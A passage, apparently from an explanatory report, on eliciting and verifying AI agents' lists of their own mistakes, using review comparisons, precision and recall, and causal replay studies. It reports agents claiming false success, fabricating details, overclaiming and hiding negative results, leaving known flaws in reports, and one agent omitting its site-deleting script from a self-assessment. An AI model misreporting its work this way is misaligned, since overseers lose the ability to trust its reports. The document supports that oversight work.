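The share of replies with fabricated details, such as figures from a file that the model never received, fell from 28.3% at baseline to 14.3% under the transparency instruction and 0.8% with the four fields. The models did not achieve this by refusing to help, as the share of replies that annotators judged useful rose from 74.9% to 89.2% and then to 98.8%.

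The baseline errors were concentrated in a few kinds of request. Among the three models that the researchers tested first (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron Super 3), false success reached 85.0% when the user forced a choice. It was also common when the user asked the model to conceal the failure, but close to zero when the wording was neutral, the request was urgent or the user stated an expected answer. The tasks also differed between these groups, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Asking a model to "list your ten worst mistakes" also forces a choice, since it leaves no room for "I found two" or "I can't tell".

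There are good reasons not to apply the 0.8% to mistake lists. The tasks were synthetic, in English and mostly one step long, and the model was shown the failure message. For a mistake list, the model has to search a long session for errors that may not have produced any message. The researchers also report no second, independent annotation of the replies, and the annotators could often recognise the four-field replies by their format.

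More importantly for false admissions, every task contained a failure, so Zhu and colleagues couldn't measure whether the four fields make a model report problems when everything has worked. They also changed the wording, rules and format at once, so we can't tell which of the four fields matters, or whether the fields matter more than the accompanying rules.

### A better request

The user with the broken invoice import could write this instead:

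> The supplier invoice import still fails. The cause may or may not be something you did. First list what I asked you to do in this session, then check your work against that list and report any mistakes you find. For each one, give the step where it happened, an exact quotation from the conversation or tool output that shows it, and the instruction or result it conflicts with. Order the mistakes by how much each one contributed to the import failing. If you can't judge that for a mistake, say so. If you find no mistakes, write "none". If you can't tell whether you made any, say what information is missing. Don't fix anything yet.

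The reworded request still includes the fact that the import failed, because the outcome check has established this and withholding it would make the search harder. But the request no longer implies that the agent must have made a mistake, since the supplier might have changed the file format overnight.

Leaving out the number of mistakes to list has the best support, from Yang's proofreading test and the lists of side effects. Putting off the fix and listing the instructions first both have direct support from code review. Nobody seems to have tested any of the three on a list of mistakes, but they all take little effort and it is easy to see how they would work.

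The forced-choice result suggests that letting the model answer "none" should help, but this is mostly an inference. It is also unlikely to be enough. Jin and Chen's simplest prompt let the models approve the code with a single word, and the models still rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs on HumanEval.

Asking for the step and the quotation mainly helps the reader. No experiment here isolates their effect on false admissions, and asking for evidence can lead the model to invent it. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies that supported false claims and found invented evidence in about 12% of them, almost always after the user had asked for a written piece backing the claim. The reader can easily catch an invented quotation by searching the record, but an invented explanation may be impossible to check, so the request drops "explain why you made each one". If the user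 wants reasons, it is better to ask for them separately, after confirming that the mistakes happened.

"Worst" could mean the mistake that did the most damage, broke the clearest instruction, or is hardest to undo. In the invoice session, the false statement about the tests might be the worst breach of trust and yet have had no effect on the import. Choosing a criterion is a separate problem, but naming one in the request tells the reader what the order is supposed to represent. None of these studies tested whether naming it makes the order more accurate.

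The calmer tone has the weakest support, but using it has no drawback. The user should also accept the first answer, even if it is "none", and then check the record or get an independent review instead of pressing the model until it names a mistake.

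## Comparing the list with an independent review of the same session

Suppose the agent lists five mistakes from the invoice session in response to the reworded request. The user can compare this list with an independent review of the session to see what the agent left out.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison for a large set of failed sessions, but researchers have measured how well models and people review the records of agent runs. Those measurements matter because the comparison is reliable only if the review is accurate.

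### Counting the matches

After the outcome check, the reviewer reads the record and the files the session produced, and writes down every mistake with the step where it happened. It helps to sort the mistakes into categories only after reading. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of agent runs by hand in this way and noticed that agents sometimes replaced something missing with a plausible alternative, which a checklist of crashes and error messages would probably not have included.

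The reviewer should also be free to blame something other than the model. In almost half of one set of failed runs examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the surrounding software, not an agent, produced the final answer.

Next, the user pairs up the items on the two lists. An item that appears only on the model's list may be a false admission, and one that appears only on the reviewer's list may be an omission. Here is an invented example in which the model lists five mistakes, the reviewer lists six, and three match:

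| Mistake | Model's list | Reviewer's list | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched the date parser to day-first order | Yes | Yes | Real |
| Said all tests passed after running only the parser tests | Yes | Yes | Real |
| Never asked whether older invoices had to keep working | Yes | Yes | Real |
| Renamed the amount column without permission | Yes | No | Real |
| Ignored a warning about file encoding | Yes | No | No such warning |
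| Left the currency field unconverted | No | Yes | Real |
| Overwrote the user's sample file | No | Yes | Real |
| Used an outdated library | No | Yes | The user had asked for it |

Precision is the share of the model's items that match the review, here 3/5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the reviewer's items that the model also listed, here 3/6, or 0.50.

These figures are correct only if the reviewer made no mistakes, so the user should check them against the record. In the example, the reviewer missed the renamed column and wrongly objected to the library. Correcting both errors gives six real mistakes, of which the model listed four. Its precision rises to 4/5, or 0.80, and its recall to 4/6, or 0.67. The user should also check the items on which the model and the reviewer agree, because two models can make the same wrong assumption.

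Some mistakes may be missing from both lists. The reviewer found five real mistakes, and the model listed three (60%) of them. If the model also caught 60% of all the mistakes, its four real items would put the total at about 6.7. The two lists together contain six, so perhaps one is missing from both. This estimate assumes that the model and the reviewer miss mistakes independently. Subtle mistakes are hard for both to see, so the true total is probably higher.

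It also helps to mark which of the model's items had already produced an error message, because a list made up entirely of such items adds little to what a text search would find. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) separates cases where an agent noticed its own mistake from cases where it only reacted to an error on the screen.

One session gives very rough figures. If the list has five items, changing the verdict on one moves precision by 0.20. A team that wants to know how far to trust its agent's lists should add up the counts from a few dozen sessions.

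### What counts as the same mistake

The user should choose a matching rule before reading either list, because it's tempting to accept loose matches afterwards. A reasonable rule is that both items must describe the same action, or the same failure to act, and the same fault in it. The items can differ on why the model made the mistake or how much it mattered.

The comparison should allow some difference in which step is blamed, since one account may name the date edit and the other the misread column header that led to it. *DeFA* (2026), which tests a method for finding the step responsible for a failure, scores answers by whether they name the exact step, a step within one of it, or a step within three. Allowing three steps either way is sensible in a session of several hundred steps, but in a ten-step session it could mean accepting seven of the ten possible answers.

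The model and the reviewer may also use different thresholds for what to report. Reviewers in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) looked for the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the agent's chance of finishing the task with its remaining actions, and did not count harmless exploration. If the model lists every detour and the reviewer lists only errors that materially reduced the chance of success, the model's list will have low precision even though neither account is wrong.

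Matching the items on two real lists can be hard. In *I Asked Claude to Grade Its Recent Performance*, the writer Phil Simon compares his six complaints from five weeks of using Claude with Claude's own assessment, in which it gave itself a C-minus. Both mention bad advice that nearly made him lose a domain name and ignored instructions in his custom skills (saved instructions for particular tasks). But Claude split the ignored instructions into at least two criticisms. These should count as one item, because otherwise a model could raise its precision by repeating itself. It is also unclear whether Claude's "multiple wrong technical diagnoses" covers Simon's complaint that it told him he could do things he couldn't.

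Claude wrote a script that deleted all the content on Simon's site, although Simon had warned it of that risk. Claude did not mention this in its self-assessment. This is only an anecdote, and Simon had not reviewed the sessions systematically. He asked Claude to assess several weeks' work, and the conversation about the script may not have been in its context.

### The same request after a success

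A user who asks for mistakes only after failures can't tell how the model would answer after a success. To find out, the user can make the same request after a session that passed its outcome check. Both requests should leave out the result, because otherwise any difference between the lists might come from telling the model that it had failed.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) shows why the control is necessary. In its experiment, a Mistral model judged 660 runs by a customer-service agent, of which only 64 had succeeded, and called 99% of all the runs failures. A test on failed runs alone would have made it look like an excellent detector. The probabilities it gave for its verdicts did not rank failed runs above successful ones either. A successful run could end with the same polite hand-off to a human as a failed one,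 and only the final state of the database distinguished them.

A mistake that the model lists after a success may still be real. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports at least one marked error in 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful runs. In those successful runs, the agents had recovered from the error or reached the right answer despite it. The successful session therefore needs an independent review too, and the comparison should use the number of false admissions.

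Suppose a model lists five mistakes after a typical failure, one of them false, and four after a typical success, three of them false. It seems to be filling out the list whether or not the session succeeded, so the user should not infer much from the list's length. The sessions compared should also be about equally long, since a longer one gives the model more to list. Across all of Naagarajan and Streif's runs, ranking by number of steps alone would place a failed run above a successful one about 72% of the time.

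### Flaws that agents noticed and left in place

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with their records across 800 runs. Eight combinations of model and agent software, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each attempted 100 research tasks, most of them built from recent scientific papers. In an average of 92 steps per run, the agents planned a study, searched the literature, ran analyses, wrote a report and finally reviewed their own work. A separate agent then read the logs, code, data and reports, and sorted the problems it found into 45 types.

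In 60.5% of runs, the reviewing agent found claims in the report that it could not trace to any code or log. In 78.1%, it found overclaiming, which the researchers define as exaggerating findings while concealing negative results or failed attempts. Nobody had asked these agents for a list of mistakes, so the figures don't measure how honest such a list would be. But they are a good reason to give a reviewer the record itself, not just the agent's summary.

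*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 72% of the failed runs it examined contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it.

The most common problem in the 800 runs was what Fei and colleagues call "Uncorrected Self-Awareness", which they define as identifying a severe flaw during review but failing to fix it before delivery. The reviewing agent found it in 82.5% of runs. Fei and colleagues describe similar behaviour in a run on forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems. The agent's abstract opened by claiming that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%, but the network had barely learned anything. In its own review, the agent called that baseline "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "uninterpretable", yet it left the claim in the abstract.

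This is fairly encouraging for mistake lists. An agent that wrote down a severe flaw before anyone complained should be able to report it again when asked, as long as its review is still in the context. The user may not need to ask, because searching the record for the agent's doubts could also find the flaw.

The 82.5% counts runs in which the agent found at least one severe flaw, even if it missed others, so it doesn't measure recall. In 502 of the 800 runs, the reviewing agent found fatal errors that the final self-check had missed. Together, these counts mean that in at least 45% of runs the agent caught one serious problem and missed another. The agents worked under fixed limits on time and text, so some may have noticed a flaw too late to fix it.

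False admissions seem to have been very rare. The reviewing agent found only three runs in which the self-review had invented an error, all borderline. This is surprising given Jin and Chen's results, in which models rejected many correct programs. One possible explanation is that the reviewing agent could read the self-reviews and accepted some invented faults as real, which would also inflate the 82.5%. For a blind comparison, it makes sense to remove any self-review from the record before giving the record to the reviewer, and to look at the self-review afterwards.

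### How good the reviewer is

Fei and colleagues had three experts label 50 of the runs, then tested two automated reviewers against those labels. The first, Claude Opus 5, received only the transcript and answered once. The second, the reviewing agent, could open all the files and run code.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, transcript only | 70.2% | 63.5% | 0.53 |
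| Reviewing agent with all files | 85.4% | 80.7% | 0.75 |

Cohen's κ (kappa) measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two reviewers agree on a share *p* of their judgements, and chance alone would make them agree on a share *e*, then κ = (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The reviewing agent agreed with the experts on 92.1% of judgements, but κ was 0.75 because most types of problem are absent from most runs, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 68%.

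A user who pastes a transcript into a chat window gets a review closer to the weaker reviewer's. Attaching the files as well is probably worthwhile, but they may not account for the whole difference, because the reviewing agent also followed a detailed set of rules, and a program sent its analysis back if it cited too little evidence.

Even when scored against the better reviewer, the reviewing agent, a mistake list that agreed perfectly with the experts would have a precision of only 0.81, because the agent missed 19% of what the experts found. Its recall would be 0.85, because 15% of the agent's findings were not among the experts'. The user should therefore check unmatched items against the record before calling them false admissions or omissions.

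Naming the responsible step is harder, and to test it researchers need failures where they already know that step. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) creates these by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, injecting an error there and letting the agent continue. The researchers keep the run only if it now fails, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. This gave them 12,326 failed runs.

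Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, gave three models 311 of these runs, which came from an agent playing a text-based game about household tasks. Each run had 30 steps, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. GPT-4.1 named the right step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. The models clearly used information from the record, but each was still wrong more than 40% of the time.

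The reviewers' accuracy fell by 42 to 46 points when Xu and Gao removed the agent's written reasoning from the record. A reviewer may do much worse with any record that leaves the reasoning out. The size of the drop may be particular to this test, though, because the injected error often appeared in the reasoning. In one run, for example, the agent wrote that a book was ready to be placed before it had found one.

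### Shortcuts in the tests

Some systems score much higher on such tests without diagnosing the failure. Xu and Gao built a simple classifier that looked at the words of each step in isolation. It found the injected error in all 311 runs. In this set, the agent's reasoning happened to stop right after the error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

Xu and Gao trained small models on the labels, and these models scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the small models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9. On a real session, a reviewer that scores 58% by reading the run may be more useful than one that scores 100% because it has learned to detect where the reasoning stops.

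Errors that agents make on their own are a better guide than injected ones. Xu and Gao also used AFTraj, a test set that contains both kinds. On its 55 natural failures, GPT-4.1 identified the first faulty turn 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.0% for a classifier that used only the words of each turn. On the injected errors, the classifier scored 65.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 48.1%.

Naagarajan and Streif found an even simpler shortcut. On three sets of failed runs that they built from τ-bench, an existing test of customer-service agents, a rule that always named the last step matched the label in 67%, 88% and 96% of cases. On Who&When, an older collection of failed runs, the best rule of this kind is right only 12% to 16% of the time.

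The high scores come from how the researchers assigned the labels. For each run, they looked for the first change to the database that made the customer's goal unachievable. Only 66 of the 596 failures they checked, or 11.1%, had one. In the others, the agent stopped while the goal was still achievable, and the researchers by convention labeled the point where it stopped. On failures with a verified change of this kind, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

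GPT-4o scored below the last-step rule on these three sets because it tended to name an earlier root cause, which might well be more useful to someone trying to understand the failure. Much of the Mistral model's apparent error came from a different definition of the decisive step. When the researchers told the model that giving up counted as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another.

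When a user compares a model's mistake list with an independent review, the model and the reviewer need the same definition of the step they are looking for. A team that scores its lists by step should also score two baselines that ignore the session's content, one that always picks the first step and one that always picks the last. The team should then judge the lists by how much they improve on the better baseline.

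### When human reviewers disagree

People don't always agree on where an agent went wrong either. *CatchBench* (2026) reports 89.1% agreement between annotators who labelled 8,509 agent steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. That figure includes agreement on the easy steps, so agreement on which steps were wrong can be much lower. If two reviewers each mark eight steps as wrong in a 100-step session, with three in common, they agree on 90% of the steps, but each has marked only three of the eight that the other marked.

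Agreement can be much lower on the type of mistake. Human reviewers in *ATBench* (2026), a safety test that uses synthetic agent records, chose the same type of failure 67.3% of the time, and some of the categories were very close in meaning. A user comparing two lists can therefore still count a match when one calls the date error "careless" and the other calls it "a misread requirement".

Reviewers agree more with practice and clearer categories. The three experts in Fei and colleagues' study reached a κ of 0.85 only in the fifth round of labelling, after revising the categories along the way. Two colleagues reviewing their first failed session will probably agree less.

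*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that more than one step can reasonably count as the source of a failure, and that analysts may name different ones. Naagarajan and Streif also examined 143 agent records from another collection and found that 81.1% had more than one marked error, with an average of about four. It is therefore better to ask the reviewer for every mistake than for the one that caused the failure.

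If the result matters, a second person can review some of the same sessions, and the team can calculate precision and recall between the two reviewers. If one reviewer finds only 60% of what the other found, a mistake list with a recall of 0.60 is doing about as well as a person would.

### The reviewer in Claude Science

Claude Science, Anthropic's product for scientific work, includes an automatic reviewer. It checks the claims in Claude's recent responses against the plan the user approved, the saved files and the record of what ran. It looks for results that Claude reported without computing them, numbers that don't match the file they came from, citations that don't support a claim, and planned steps that Claude didn't complete.

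These checks target the kinds of gap Fei and colleagues found between reports and records. In the invoice session, a reviewer who runs them should catch the false statement that all tests had passed. The reviewer might not catch the faulty date parser, because Claude would have made exactly the edit it reported.

The reviewer does not rerun analyses, so if a calculation produced a wrong number and Claude reported it faithfully, the reviewer would see a claim that matches the record. It can object when a conclusion doesn't follow from the method Claude used, but it doesn't judge whether that was the right method for the question. Users can add checks but can't remove the built-in ones. Anthropic's description gives no error rates, so users can't yet compare this reviewer with the reviewing agent in the 800-run study.

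Each of the reviewer's findings appears in the conversation with the claim, the evidence and a link to the relevant part of the transcript. Claude then has to correct the work or explain why the finding doesn't apply. This is useful during a project, but it interferes with a blind comparison. Even if the reviewer had no access to the mistake list, Claude has the reviewer's findings in the conversation and may repeat them when the user asks for its mistakes. The two lists would then match closely without showing that Claude could have found the errors itself. To test that, the user can turn off automatic review for the session, ask for the mistake list, and then request a review from a reviewer without access to the list.

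## Testing whether a listed mistake caused the failure

A mistake the model lists may have had nothing to do with the failure, even if an independent reviewer and the session record both confirm that it happened. For example, if the invoice agent switched the date parser to the wrong order but switched it back ten minutes later, correcting the first edit would not have prevented the failure.

### Real mistakes that changed nothing

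Agents often recover from real mistakes, as the errors in successful deep-research runs showed. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro read 1,828 records from multi-agent systems and mark errors that did not decide the outcome on their own. It found at least one such error in 54.3% of the successful runs and 75.2% of the failed ones. The agents corrected about a fifth of these errors immediately or in the next turn, and worked around another seventh by taking a different route. In one maths problem, an assistant derived an impossible equation, dropped the algebra and found the right answer with a short program. A list of that assistant's mistakes could correctly include the faulty algebra, even though it had no effect on the result.

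*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, similarly concludes that success depends on whether the agent recovers from an error, not on whether it makes one. It also reports that most failed runs continued long after success had become impossible. The mistakes made after that point are real and often easy to see, but they came too late to have caused the failure.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took failed runs by a coding agent on real software issues, restored the agent's working environment at many points in each run, and let the agent continue many times from each point. The share of continuations after step *t* that passed the tests estimates *V*(*t*), the agent's chance of success after that step. The loss at step *t* is *V*(*t* − 1) − *V*(*t*). Separately, four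 models read the records of the runs and named the first mistake in each.

Across 47 failed runs, the four models named a step 162 times. In 107 of these (66%), the agent's chance of success did not fall at the named step. In 43, the step came after the point where the task was almost certainly lost. The models named a step within the interval where the biggest loss occurred only seven times. A human annotator did little better, since the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten annotator-labeled steps that were tested.

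This is weaker evidence against the four models than it looks. Shen and colleagues typically ran 16 continuations on each side of a named step, so random variation could easily hide a loss of 10 percentage points. Also, *V*(*t* − 1) already accounts for the mistakes the agent usually makes. Suppose an agent misreads the date format nearly every time it opens the supplier file. Its chance of success is then low both before and after the misreading, so the measured loss is close to zero, even though a correction might rescue the run. Testing whether a correction would help requires making it and continuing the run from there.

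### How a replay works

A replay tests one listed mistake. For the date edit in the invoice session, a team would do the following:

1. Restore the files, the data and the conversation to their state just before the second edit.
2. Replace that edit with one that keeps the month first, and add its result to the conversation.
3. Let the same agent, with the same settings, continue on its own until it finishes.
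4. Run the outcome check on the result.
5. Repeat these steps several times, because the agent won't do exactly the same thing each time.
6. Run the same number of replays with the original edit left as it was.

The replays in the last step are placebo replays. If the team runs *k* replays of each kind, and *c* of the corrected ones and *p* of the placebo ones succeed, then

causal repair = *c*/*k* − *p*/*k*

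If the agent succeeds in four of five corrected replays and one of five placebo replays, causal repair is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, or 60 percentage points. A negative value means the agent did better with its original action.

Without the placebo, the correction would get the credit for every recovery that the agent would have made on a second try anyway. Huang and colleagues show how large this error can be. They restored failed runs to a marked error and continued them with either the original step or a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are some of the results, with 50 failed runs in each row:

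| System and test | Succeeded with the original step | Succeeded with the corrected step | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathChat, maths word problems | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 |
| MathChat, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 |
| Magentic-One, general assistant tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 |

Only the second row shows a clear benefit from the corrections. Corrected replays recovered at about the same rate in the first two rows, but nearly all of the recoveries on the word problems also happened without a correction, and the remaining 7.3 points could be chance.

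Success can depend on luck. When Huang and colleagues replayed successful Magentic-One runs with nothing changed, only 36.7% succeeded again. If an agent is that inconsistent, it may fail without any particular mistake being the cause.

The 41-point gain on the multiple-choice questions may also overstate how well Gemini identified the mistakes. A corrected message about a multiple-choice question can contain the answer, so some runs may have succeeded because Gemini answered the question itself. A fair replay has to limit how much help the correction gives.

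A simple retry can mislead in the same way as a replay without a placebo. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) compared three ways of rerunning 536 failed web tasks: with no guidance, after the system had reflected on its failure, and with feedback from a critic. With three attempts each, the two guided methods did no better than the unguided one. So if a new attempt succeeds after a user pastes in a mistake list, the success alone is weak evidence that the list was right.

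### Thirteen models diagnosing 62 failures

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used causal repair to score how well models diagnose failed runs. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they looked up orders, read policies, issued refunds and emailed customers. A program then compared the final state with the correct one, checking refunds to the cent. The simulation is deterministic, so the researchers could restore any earlier state by running the recorded actions again. They checked that every action produced exactly the same output as before.

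The researchers wanted repeatable failures, so they required an agent to fail at least two of three attempts at a task. They then replayed the agent's own action five times from just before its first irreversible action, such as a refund, and kept the failure only if at most one replay succeeded. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps.

Thirteen models diagnosed each failure. Each model received the task, the agent's instructions, the list of tools and the complete record. The researchers told it that the run had failed but not why. It had to name one step and give one replacement action. The software deleted or shortened any free text in that action so that the model could not send the agent a plan. The agent then continued the run five times from the replacement and five times from its original action.

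Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the scores don't establish a ranking. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku scored +47.4 when the researchers raised its setting.

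A single action raised the success rate by about half, which is a good result on tasks the agents had repeatedly failed. The placebo was still necessary because, even on these failures, replaying the agent's own action from a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time.

Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Some runs contain several independent mistakes that a single action can't fix. Causal repair averaged 13.4 points in the 13 runs whose final state had at least three kinds of error, compared with 73.5 points in the 12 runs where the only problems were a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email.

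The average scores also don't show how much the diagnosis of a single failure can vary. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose all 62 failures a second time, it chose the same step on 74% of them. Its average barely changed, from +37.1 to +33.5, but the causal repair for an individual failure changed by 21 points on average. That variation matters more than the average to a user with one failed session. Asking twice takes little effort, and if the model blames a different step the second time, its diagnosis may not be reliable.

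Naagarajan and Streif found that always blaming the last step can score well against some sets of labels, but it did badly here. When the researchers made GPT-6.1 Sol correct the last step of every run, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1, although it could still choose the replacement action. The last step is sometimes the right one to correct. When models chose it themselves, in runs where the only thing wrong was a missing action at the end, 90% of the continuations succeeded.

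Agreement between models helps in choosing where to try a correction, but it does not replace the replay. Corrections at the step that most other models chose had an average causal repair of 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 for corrections elsewhere. But GPT-6 Astra, which chose the majority's step most often (on 87% of the failures), scored +42.9, the same as the average for all 13 models.

### What the scores leave open

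These scores don't show how well a model can diagnose its own session. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was not one of the 13 diagnosing models, produced 41 of the 62 failures. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 produced the other 21 and were also diagnosing models, so each diagnosed some failures by an agent running on the same model. But they were given these failures as records in a new prompt, with reasoning switched on, while the failing agents had worked without it. Canale and Soulis don't report separate scores for these cases. The results therefore apply to an independent review, or at most to asking the same model in a new session.

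Telling the models that the run had failed also made the task easier than reviewing a session with an unknown result. This condition is realistic for a user who has already checked the outcome.

The study has other limits, most of which Canale and Soulis acknowledge. All the failures came from one simulated business and two kinds of task, late-delivery compensation and product recalls. The agents were small models, and each diagnosis could change only one action. The researchers tested a second wording of the request on only one model, GPT-6 Luna. Its score fell by 6.5 points, about as much as chance could explain.

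Choosing only repeatable failures may matter most for users of stronger agents. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which completed 92% of the late-delivery tasks at the first attempt. In 210 attempts they found only three failures that met the first condition, and the agent recovered in 60% to 80% of the placebo replays for each, so they could not use any of them. A strong agent's failure may therefore often be bad luck that a rerun would fix, although three failures are far too few to estimate how often.

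### The email at step 43

One of the failures shows how much depends on the exact correction. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the last of its refunds at step 42, emailed the customer at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. The checking program reported only one fault, a missing or incomplete email to the customer. The 13 models proposed these corrections:

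| Correction | Models | Corrected replays that succeeded | Placebo replays that succeeded | Causal repair in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 7 | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a different email | 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 2 | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1/5 | 0/5 | +20 |
| Step 42: raise a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 | 1 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 |

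Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed the refund change. The checking program had found nothing wrong with the refunds, so the change probably introduced an error into correct work. Judging from the replay, acting on the item "refunded €2.66 instead of €12.26" would have made the result worse, even though it would look precise and useful in a written mistake list.

The placebo must start at the same step as the correction. At step 43, the placebo sent the original email again, and the agent rarely recovered. At step 42, the placebo repeated the original refund, but the agent then wrote a new email, and three of the five attempts succeeded. Comparing the refund change with the step 43 placebo would have given −20 points instead of −60.

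Five replays of each kind are enough to detect a large effect but not a moderate one. A difference between 5/5 and 1/5 is unlikely to be chance, especially as other models' emails at step 43 succeeded almost as often. The refund result is less certain, because with three successes among ten replays, chance alone would put all three in the same group of five one time in six. The evidence that the refund change had no effect comes partly from the checking program, which had accepted the original amounts.

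### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis also tested whether a model that can repair a failure afterwards could have prevented it. A supervising model followed each recorded run in order and saw each irreversible action before it took effect. It could replace one action per run. The runs included the same 62 failures and 25 successes, and the researchers did not tell the supervisor which was which.

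GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair on the 62 failures was 45.2 points when it diagnosed them afterwards and 30.6 points when it supervised them live, a statistically significant difference of 14.5 points (from unrounded scores). The three other models that did both jobs, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, showed no significant difference, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

Sol seems to have been better at noticing that something was wrong than at choosing when to intervene. It intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only 3 of the 25 successful ones, but often too early. In failing runs, 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent could then read the right document and still make the same mistake later. Having fewer steps to choose from doesn't explain the gap, because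 90% of Sol's diagnoses after the failure named a step where a live supervisor could also have acted.

A model that explains a failure well in its mistake list would not necessarily have caught the mistake in time. It writes the list with information it didn't have during the work, namely that the run failed and how it ended.

### Whether every causal claim needs a replay

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should run a counterfactual test before blaming an agent's failure on something in its history, rather than rely on reading the record. In this test, researchers restore the agent partway through the run, change only the part of the history blamed for the failure, and let the same agent continue to see what would have happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would also accept a less demanding method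 of diagnosis if researchers had validated it against such tests.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp keep the files and data fixed and change only what the agent sees, whereas ReplayRCA replaces an action, which changes both the simulated business and what the agent has read. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's method suits a claim such as "the agent kept going wrong because it had written earlier that dates were day-first". But if that statement had already led to a bad edit, correcting it in the conversation would mean the agent's history no longer matched its files. The replay would then have to start before the statement, or correct the files as well as the statement.

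They also want evidence that the restored state behaves like the original, because a saved copy can seem perfect but be incomplete. They tested this on 24 saved states from a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies of each state behaved identically to one another, but their tool failures differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time. The copies were missing the position of the random number generator, and adding it removed every difference.

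The differences never changed the final result in this test, but they could hardly have done so, because a fixed program chose the actions and retried until it succeeded. Nobody yet knows how much such differences affect replays with a real model. Researchers should at least compare a restored run with the original, not just with other restored copies.

Testing one item from a mistake list to this standard takes about ten continuations, and a team can limit testing to the items it intends to act on. Shen and colleagues needed far more, an average of 331 for each failed run, to map how the agent's chance of success changed. The number of continuations is a good reason to leave some causal claims untested, but those claims are no better supported as a result.

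Some failures also can't be replayed. PocketOS couldn't return to the moment before its agent deleted the production database, and nobody should rerun the agent on a live system to test the cause. A team with a suitable backup can use an isolated copy, but that doesn't always work. Shen and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments and could exactly rebuild only 70 of 94 runs, because some commands printed different output each time. When a replay is impossible, a model's claim about the cause may still be the best available explanation, but the team should describe it as untested.

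A more fundamental objection is that a failure can have several valid repair points. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could rescue the run. A successful replay therefore shows that a correction was enough to rescue the run, but not that it fixed the first or only cause. That may be all that matters to a user who wants the import to work, but someone who wants to know why the agent went wrong needs more.

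A failed replay also doesn't prove that the corrected mistake was harmless. If the mistakes in the date parser and the currency field would each have broken the import, correcting only one would still leave it broken, and testing them one at a time would make both look harmless. When the team has good reason from the record to suspect two mistakes, it should also run a replay with both corrected.

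Some failures have no decisive step partway through. *Before the Fall*, a study of agents using tools for tasks such as calendars and refunds, used replays to examine 25 natural failures. It traced 13 to a point partway through the run and classed 5 as lost from the start. The other 7 behaved too inconsistently to classify. The study recommends reporting this uncertainty instead of assigning every failure a root cause, which seems right. A model asked for its worst mistake will usually name one in all three situations.

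Replay results can also improve the diagnosis. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a model name a suspected step, tested a correction there, and used a change from failure to success as evidence for revising the diagnosis. On four tests, this located errors more accurately than other methods using the same diagnosing model.

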